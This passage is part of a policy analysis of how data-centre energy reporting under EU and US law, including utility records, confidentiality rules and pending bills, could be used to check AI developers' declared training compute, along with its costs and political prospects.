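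The Directive also requires operators to publish information about their own data centres. The Commission cannot cancel that duty through a delegated regulation, which may only fill in the details of the law it supplements. Operators must therefore publish much of the information that officials must keep confidential.

This contradiction became a practical problem in the second round of returns, which covered 2024. Uptime Institute reported that confidentiality concerns compromised the data. An operator that expects the EU to keep its figures confidential but its own government to publish them has a reason to leave some out. The Netherlands, which published more openly than any other Member State, can argue that it was carrying out the Directive's duty to publish, and that the confidentiality clause covers only what operators send to the European database. An operator could reply that the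 figures are the same whichever way they reach the public.

Under both of the EU's access laws, officials must consider whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the reasons for secrecy, and they cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information about emissions into the environment. A researcher might therefore obtain emissions figures for a site's diesel generators. Grid electricity is a harder case because the emissions occur at a power station elsewhere.

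### Access for the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission. Article 5 gives access to "the Commission", not just to its energy department, and all Commission officials have the same duty of professional secrecy. The clause requires confidentiality but, unlike CIPSEA, does not expressly forbid using the data for another purpose. On this reading, the AI Office could ask the energy department for the returns.

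A developer could point to the regulation's preamble, which says the data is for planning and for assessing sustainability. It could add that the only reuse Article 5 expressly permits is of combined figures in European statistics.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), a competition case. It held that the Commission could use information from an inspection only for the purpose stated in the inspection order, but could open a new inquiry because of what its officials had seen. The AI Office's position may be slightly stronger, because the data centre regulation does not expressly limit the use of the information as the competition rules did.

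Using a return as evidence could also disclose confidential figures, because a company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it. If that evidence were a colocation landlord's return, the Commission would have to show the tenant its landlord's figures.

The AI Office could avoid most of these problems by using the returns only to decide whom to question. If a return cast doubt on a developer's documentation, the office could request the meter readings under the AI Act. The Commission can fine a developer that gives a misleading answer. However, this power applies to providers of AI models, which would not normally include the landlord or the electricity supplier.

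### Trade secrets and site security

The more detailed energy data is, the more it can reveal about business secrets. At a site used only for training, hourly readings show when a large run started and stopped, and a competitor could use them to guess when a new model would appear. A yearly total reveals much less, especially when analysts can already estimate the site's capacity from satellite images.

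Under American law, the answer depends mostly on what the government promised when it collected the data. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court let the government withhold business information from the public if the company normally keeps it private and the government promised to do the same. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned safety data on pesticides, the Court held that a company could be entitled to compensation if the government broke a guarantee of confidentiality. The company had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed to allow wider use. Legislators who want a safety regulator to use energy returns should therefore say so in the law before companies file them.

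Operators also worry about sabotage. The address of a large data centre is rarely secret, but a list of its power feeds, substations and backup generators could help an attacker. A regulator needs much of this information to check that it has counted all the electricity. The risk is a good reason not to publish the list, and the regulator would have to protect its own copy well. But neither security nor trade secrecy is a strong reason to withhold the data from a regulator with its own duty of confidentiality.

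### Getting records from the utility

CIPSEA and the European clause restrict what officials may do with returns they have collected. Neither covers a utility's own billing records, which American courts have usually let investigators obtain. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank and telephone records, customers generally have no constitutional right to privacy in records that a business keeps about them.

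A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to electricity records in *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012). The Drug Enforcement Administration wanted the records of three customers in Alaska, and their electricity cooperative refused because of its policy of protecting privacy. The court enforced the agency's subpoena and required no warrant, because the records were relevant to an investigation the agency had the power to conduct.

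More detailed readings may have more protection. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), another appeals court held that a city utility carried out a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could show what people did indoors. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not collecting the data to prosecute anyone, but said its conclusion might change if the police had easy access to the data.

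A data centre has a weaker claim to privacy than a home, but a regulator would still have a stronger legal case for subpoenaing three months of readings from one site than for seeking a permanent feed from every site. The narrower request would be enough to test a declared training run.

The regulator also needs a statute that lets it issue subpoenas, as the drug agency had. California's Attorney General enforces the state's AI safety law and has general powers to subpoena records in an investigation. But many of the data centres are in other states, and a utility in Virginia, for example, could refuse a Californian subpoena until a Virginia court backed it.

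### Four legal fixes

Reusing energy returns is attractive because they already exist, cover many sites and cost the safety regulator little, and because operators complete them without an AI investigation in mind. Each way around the confidentiality rules gives up some of these advantages.

| Fix | What it requires | Main weakness | How much of the advantage remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing gateway | A law or new survey terms that let the energy agency pass on named figures | Companies may answer less honestly | Most |
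| Copy of the same return | A duty on operators to send it to the safety regulator | The regulator may be unable to confirm that the copy is genuine | Most |
| Independent auditor | A duty to let an auditor compare meters, bills and job logs | Expensive, and the developer may choose the auditor | Little |
| Direct request | Power to demand records under AI law | The regulator has to know whom to ask | Very little, but the records are better |

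A gateway is a law that lets one agency give specified information to another for a specified use. American tax law has such gateways. Tax returns are confidential, but the tax code lists who may receive them and why. The EIA could create something similar for Form EIA-872 without amending CIPSEA by collecting a few answers, such as total electricity and on-site generation, outside the confidentiality pledge. It would have to announce this before the survey begins.

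The EIA might reasonably refuse to share the data. Congress states in CIPSEA that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete. An operator that expects an AI regulator to see its answers has a new reason to report lower figures, which would make the data less accurate for grid planners too.

The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in the House in late October, would remove the secrecy altogether. It would require the EIA to publish information about existing and proposed data centres, including their owners and their energy and water use (Edwards 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Operators could face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. State regulators would benefit as much as federal ones. The bill will lapse if Congress does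 not pass it by early January 2027.

Requiring operators to send the regulator a copy of their returns seems more practical, particularly for the states. CIPSEA binds the EIA and the people working for it, and the European clause binds the Commission and the Member States, so neither stops an operator from sharing its own return. California could require developers to supply copies for every site they use, wherever it is, using their contracts with landlords and cloud companies to obtain them. An operator might send the EIA one set of figures and the regulator another. To prevent this, the EIA could give each operator a digitally signed copy of its return to pass on to the regulator.

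An independent auditor could examine hourly readings and job logs at the site and tell the regulator only whether the declared compute was plausible. This protects trade secrets better than the other options. But it requires a new inspection rather than reusing existing reports, so its cost would limit it to a few large developers. The regulator should choose the auditor, or at least be able to reject one.

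Requesting data directly also gives up most of the savings but produces the best evidence. Hourly readings from the utility may reveal an omitted training run at a large site, which yearly returns cannot do, and no statistical pledge covers the hourly readings. For frontier developers, a legislature would therefore gain more by letting the regulator obtain utility records for a named site and period than by opening the energy agency's files. Copies of the yearly returns would be most useful for smaller sites.

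## The political case for building on environmental rules

A legislature would have to pass most of these legal fixes, so their prospects depend on who wants data centres to disclose their energy use, and why.

Supporters of reusing environmental rules could argue that a safety regulator could start work without waiting for AI chips that log their own activity, because utilities already meter every large data centre for billing and energy agencies already collect consumption figures or plan to. They could add that the extra cost would be tiny compared with that of training a frontier model. Energy disclosure also has supporters who have never thought about AI safety, such as households with rising electricity bills and towns worried about their water. With their support, a compute check based on an energy disclosure law might survive an election that led to the repeal of a law written only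 for AI.

### Meters, agencies and staff

The claim about meters is mostly true. Utilities already have hourly readings for large customers, and the main gaps are on-site generators and tenants in shared buildings.

The claim about agencies is weaker. The EIA knows how to run an energy survey, but it has no duty to examine AI models, and it reportedly lost about a third of its staff in 2025. California's Attorney General has an AI safety law to enforce but no energy statisticians. Any agency that took on the check would have to hire engineers who can spot a false job log.

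### What a compute check would cost

The EIA puts the burden of Form EIA-872 at 12,200 hours a year, or about $1.16 million at $94.94 an hour, according to Voltgrid News. The table uses the same rate to estimate what a compute check would add. It assumes that developers declare 60 models a year and that the regulator examines a fifth of them closely.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
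| Extra survey questions on peak demand and AI chips | One hour for each of 1,400 respondents | 1,400 | $0.13 million |
| Sites, dates and metered energy for every declared model | 40 hours for each of 60 models | 2,400 | $0.23 million |
| Job logs and meter records for close examination | 400 hours for each of 12 models | 4,800 | $0.46 million |
| Total for companies | | 8,600 | $0.82 million |

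The check would add about 70 per cent to the hours companies spend on the survey, and a few AI developers would do most of the extra work. The regulator's staff would cost more than those extra hours. Fifteen specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, would bring the total to about $4.6 million a year. At the earlier estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, one training run at the American threshold costs about $70 million, so a year of the check would cost less than a tenth as much.

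The EIA's estimates can be badly wrong, however. Cryptocurrency miners said they had spent more than 40 hours on a survey that the agency expected to take 30 minutes. If its estimate for the new form were also too low by a factor of 80, companies would spend $93 million a year on it, or about $66,000 each. That would be a minor expense for a 100 MW site. But a 1 MW site that pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour has an annual electricity bill of about $700,000 at full load, so its owner would have good reason to complain. An error that large is less likely this time because the EIA tested its questions in voluntary pilots first.

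### Who backs disclosure

Disclosure has support in both American parties. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly wrote to the EIA in March 2026 to request mandatory reports. They asked for hourly and peak consumption, and for the energy use of AI servers to be reported separately from that of general cloud computing. That split would help a compute check because a regulator could exclude ordinary cloud work from its calculation.

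The senators' reasons had little to do with AI itself. They wanted to improve grid planning and to stop technology companies from passing costs on to families. They mentioned air quality once and never mentioned climate change or the safety of AI models. In *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), Sen. Warren's office also complained that contracts between data centres and utilities are often confidential, and that companies regularly make landowners and public officials sign nondisclosure agreements.

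Other members of Congress have proposed their own versions. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), Hawley's bill to protect electricity customers from data centre costs, would also create a public reporting scheme. According to CongressDocket, existing data centres would report their use for the past five years and estimates for the next five. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, wants the Department of Energy to track energy and water use at large data centres that receive federal support or faster permits, according to Texas Scorecard's *Rep. Roy Files Legislation To Track Data Center Water and Energy Use*. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require disclosure and take away a tax break for AI data centres.

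Standardising measurement is one of the least controversial proposals. In June, the House Science Committee voted 34–1 for a bill to set common federal standards for studying data centres' energy and water use (Davidson 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*). The bill's sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, is a Virginia Democrat whose office says his district has more than 300 data centres, with around 200 more planned. The bill would not require operators to report, but a standard definition of IT energy would make later reports easier to compare.

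### The Data Center Oversight Act

Eugene Vindman, another Virginia Democrat, introduced the toughest of these disclosure bills on 29 October 2026. His Data Center Oversight Act would require companies to publish the energy and water use figures described earlier and to disclose any supply costs that could be added to other customers' bills, Edwards reports. They would also have to say whether a site's owner had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials, whether union workers had helped build the site, and whether it was within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, national park or home.

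Those questions show that Vindman has in mind voters near data centres, who want to know who is building them and what they will cost, and unions, which want the construction jobs. Opposition in his state is strong enough to stop projects. Developers abandoned a huge one in Prince William County after residents and environmental groups fought it.

The bill doesn't deal with training, but its fines of up to $1 million a day would matter for a compute check. A company that filed a misleading energy report and left it uncorrected for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. California's AI safety law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a developer that falsified both its energy and compute figures could risk a far larger fine for the energy figure. Another proposal before the U.S. Congress would fine negligent operators $20,000 a day, or $1.8 million over the same 90 days.

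### What the votes measure

On 19 November 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which changes Form EIA-861. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that 15 Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. Hawley and Mike Rounds of South Dakota were the only Republicans to vote against it.

The result is weak evidence of how much support energy disclosure has, because the reporting duty was a minor part of a bill that was nearly 500 pages long and mostly about permits. Hawley voted no despite being one of the Senate's main supporters of disclosure. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that major business groups, fossil fuel and renewable energy companies, and many unions backed the bill. They wanted faster approvals.

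The House vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act in September is a better measure of concern about energy bills. CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* reports that the act passed by 417 votes to 3. It won such wide support partly because it demands little. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* explains that states would have to consider making large customers pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need, but could decide against it. Google and Microsoft supported the act. The committee vote on measurement standards is the clearest sign of support for better energy data, but it came from a single committee.

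### Household bills or climate policy

In the United States, household costs are the stronger motive. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write BAAJA, said it would end "data center free-loading". ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) reports that Trump's Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, also defended BAAJA's data centre rules by pointing to local electricity prices. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) presents the Act as a source of faster permits, lower costs and jobs.

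Many of the largest environmental groups opposed the Act. The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and the League of Conservation Voters objected that it would weaken environmental reviews and make fossil fuel projects easier to approve. The Sierra Club had supported the EIA's survey of cryptocurrency miners in 2024, so an organisation can favour energy reporting and still oppose the law that introduces it. The motive is different in Europe, where data centre reporting comes from a law on saving energy.

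The data a regulator can expect depends on what people are worried about. People worried about bills want to know a site's peak demand, its electricity prices and who paid for its grid connection. Peak demand is useful for the upper-bound test, and utilities already record it.

But a company can satisfy many of those people by building its own power plant. Seven technology companies promised in March to "build, bring, or buy" the new power they need, and Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, reports that the White House expanded the pledge in July. If a site generates its own electricity, its neighbours' bills may stop being an issue, but the utility's meter also stops recording its consumption. Neighbours may still object to noise and air pollution, as they did in Southaven, but those complaints tend to produce emissions permits, which are less useful than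 meter readings for checking compute.

### The midterms and public opinion

Data centres became an issue in races and ballot measures across the country in the November 2026 midterm elections. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on construction, according to E&E News. Two weeks after the election, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Top House Republican stands firm against data center bans* that support for a pause was growing, but that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House energy committee, remained firmly opposed.

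That pressure could help disclosure, since a reporting duty is an easy concession for a politician who wants to act but opposes a ban. It could also crowd out disclosure if activists come to see reports as a way to avoid a decision. Control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*, which should improve the prospects of the Democratic bills. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by then.

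Polls also support this. Edwards mentions a September 2026 Pew Research Center survey which found that Americans' views of data centres' possible environmental and economic effects had become more negative since the start of the year. In a 2025 poll by Heatmap Pro, a company that tracks local opposition to energy projects, 44 per cent of respondents said they would welcome a data centre nearby and 42 per cent said they would oppose it.

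Most Americans also support AI safety rules for their own sake. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. None of these questions was about energy reports, and people often support a general principle more than a specific law. Still, the Gallup result suggests that supporters of a compute check have little to gain from disguising it as an energy measure.

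### Climate rules are being repealed

Governments are weakening many of the rules that a compute check might use. The EPA has proposed ending emissions reports for most kinds of facility, and Germany's coalition has agreed to cut its energy efficiency law back to the European minimum. *DOE wants to 'permanently end' appliance efficiency requirements* (Walton, 2026) reports a similar move by the US Department of Energy in July. A safety regulator that depended on such rules could lose its data because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

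But the same American administration is expanding energy statistics. It proposed Form EIA-872 and signed the law that changes Form EIA-861. The legal authority for these surveys dates from the oil embargo of 1973, when the government did not know how much fuel the country had. ARI recounts that a witness told a Senate committee the following year that the government was "woefully ignorant of basic energy facts". Congress responded by giving the government powers to demand data from energy companies and large consumers, and those powers have lasted half a century. A compute check would be safer if it used energy statistics and utility records instead of climate rules.

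Even those are not entirely secure. ARI warned before the November proposal that the EIA's plan for a mandatory survey could change with the agency's leadership, priorities or budget. Only Congress can make the survey permanent.

### A second purpose could split the coalition

A legislator who supports energy reporting out of concern about electricity costs may oppose AI regulation. If they learned that a safety regulator was using the reports to investigate developers, they could vote against the next disclosure bill. Operators might also become less candid with the EIA.

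The remedy is to announce the second purpose from the start. This might lose some votes, but probably fewer than if the purpose came out later. Some supporters of disclosure already want both purposes. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

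A few questions really do serve both purposes. ARI wants operators to report training and inference separately so that grid operators can keep enough reserves ready for the sudden swings in demand that training causes. A safety regulator would want the same split to estimate training compute. Opponents may still suspect ARI's motives because it is an AI policy group, so the proposal would be more persuasive if grid operators also asked for separate figures.

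### Industry will seek secrecy and exemptions

AI companies have good commercial reasons to resist detailed reports. ARI cites a 2024 study of thirteen large data centre operators, which found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from that of the rest of the business.

Exemptions can also come quickly. The Senate passed S. 5848, the bill that would exempt some data centres from grid-cost rules, by unanimous consent on the day BAAJA became law. Johnson reports that House leaders put it on a fast-track list, where it needs a two-thirds majority. Geman expects further lobbying over data centre payments as federal agencies put the Act into effect. The definition of a computing site on the new Form EIA-861 would be an obvious target for lobbying, because a narrow definition could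 remove a site from the statistics without a public vote.

Lawmakers have started to oppose secrecy about data centres, though sometimes only in small ways. The U.S. House's *No Data Center NDAs Act* would stop members of Congress, but not local officials, from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centres.

However, companies do not always oppose regulation. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for large technology companies, supported the approach of the Ratepayer Protection Act while denying that its members were to blame for higher prices. Accurate energy figures could help the group prove that they were not. Companies would probably also accept confidential reports to a regulator more readily than publication, which a compute check does not need. A bill like Vindman's therefore requires more openness than the check does, and may provoke more opposition as a result.

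### Annual statistics could create false confidence

A politician could point to 1,400 completed returns and claim that the government now monitors AI training. That would be untrue of the largest sites, where a yearly total can hide many runs above the American threshold. Legislators could also use the claim as a reason to reject a better check.

More frequent figures would reduce the problem. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed in a draft U.S. Senate amendment that reports include monthly totals for energy use, along with yearly PUE and the method of any on-site generation. A 90-day run can fall in at most four calendar months, and under the cautious assumptions used earlier, an H100 run at the American threshold needs about 25 GWh. A regulator could therefore clear any site that used less than 25 GWh in every period of four consecutive months. That limit is equivalent to an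 average of about 8.6 MW, roughly three times the limit for yearly totals.

Monthly totals would still be far too coarse for a frontier developer's campus. To guard against false confidence, a regulator could publish with its results the smallest undeclared run it could have detected at each size of site. For the largest sites, that figure would be well above the legal threshold, so legislators could see that they also needed job logs and hourly readings.

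### The American compute reporting plan of 2023–24

The United States has already tried requiring reports on AI training directly. President Biden did this in Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including who held the finished model, how they protected it, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

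The department published a draft rule in September 2024 that would have required companies to report every quarter, including on work they planned for the next six months. The rule covered clusters with a theoretical peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or more than 330 hours each. The rule never took effect because President Trump revoked the order first.

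| | Draft compute rule of 2024 | Proposed Form EIA-872 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | At most 15 companies | About 1,400 respondents |
| Cut-off | 10^26 operations, or about 100,000 H100s | 1 MW |
| Frequency | Quarterly, including plans | Yearly |
| Company time | 5,000 hours a year | 12,200 hours a year |
| Identifies the model | Yes | No indication that it would |
| Independent record to compare | Not part of the rule | Utility bills |
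| Legal basis | Executive order, since revoked | Energy statistics laws passed by Congress |

The compute rule was better suited to AI safety because it covered the companies and models that matter. It also took less than half as much of the companies' time in total. But the developers supplied the figures, and the draft had no routine check against electricity records. Its legal basis was also weak because it relied on an executive order, which a later President could cancel. A compute reporting law passed by Congress would not have that weakness.

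If legislators could pass only one system for frontier developers, direct reporting of training compute would be the better choice. Energy returns cannot replace it, because a regulator needs a developer's declaration before it has anything to check. But the regulator also needs an outside record, such as energy returns, to check the declaration against.

### A combined approach

A combined law could keep the two kinds of report separate and make them easy to compare. Developers would declare each model's compute, number format and utilisation, and list every site they used, with dates and metered energy. Operators would still send their energy returns to the energy agency. The safety regulator would get copies of the returns for the listed sites, and could demand hourly utility readings and job logs if the figures disagreed.

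Giving each data centre a single identification number would cost little. If the operator, the utility and the developer all had to use it, a regulator could match their records without guessing from names and addresses. The regulator could also notice more easily when a utility supplied a site that had filed no return.

Parts of this approach already exist separately. Erben and colleagues suggested checking declared compute against energy use, but did not design a reporting system to do it. ARI comes closest to such a system with its proposal for a mandatory national survey that separates training from inference, but argues for it only on energy grounds. Hawley has sponsored an energy disclosure bill and an AI testing bill. Both would give the work to the Department of Energy, but he has not connected them. The European AI Act already requires a model's compute and energy use to be reported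 in the same document, but not the names of the sites. No American bill introduced by early December 2026 appears to combine all these parts.

Supporters could begin without a new law. The EIA is taking comments on Form EIA-872 until 26 January 2027, and grid planners, consumer groups and AI safety groups could all ask the agency to include peak demand, on-site generation and a permanent site number. Each item has a use in energy policy, so the agency could justify collecting them without mentioning AI training.
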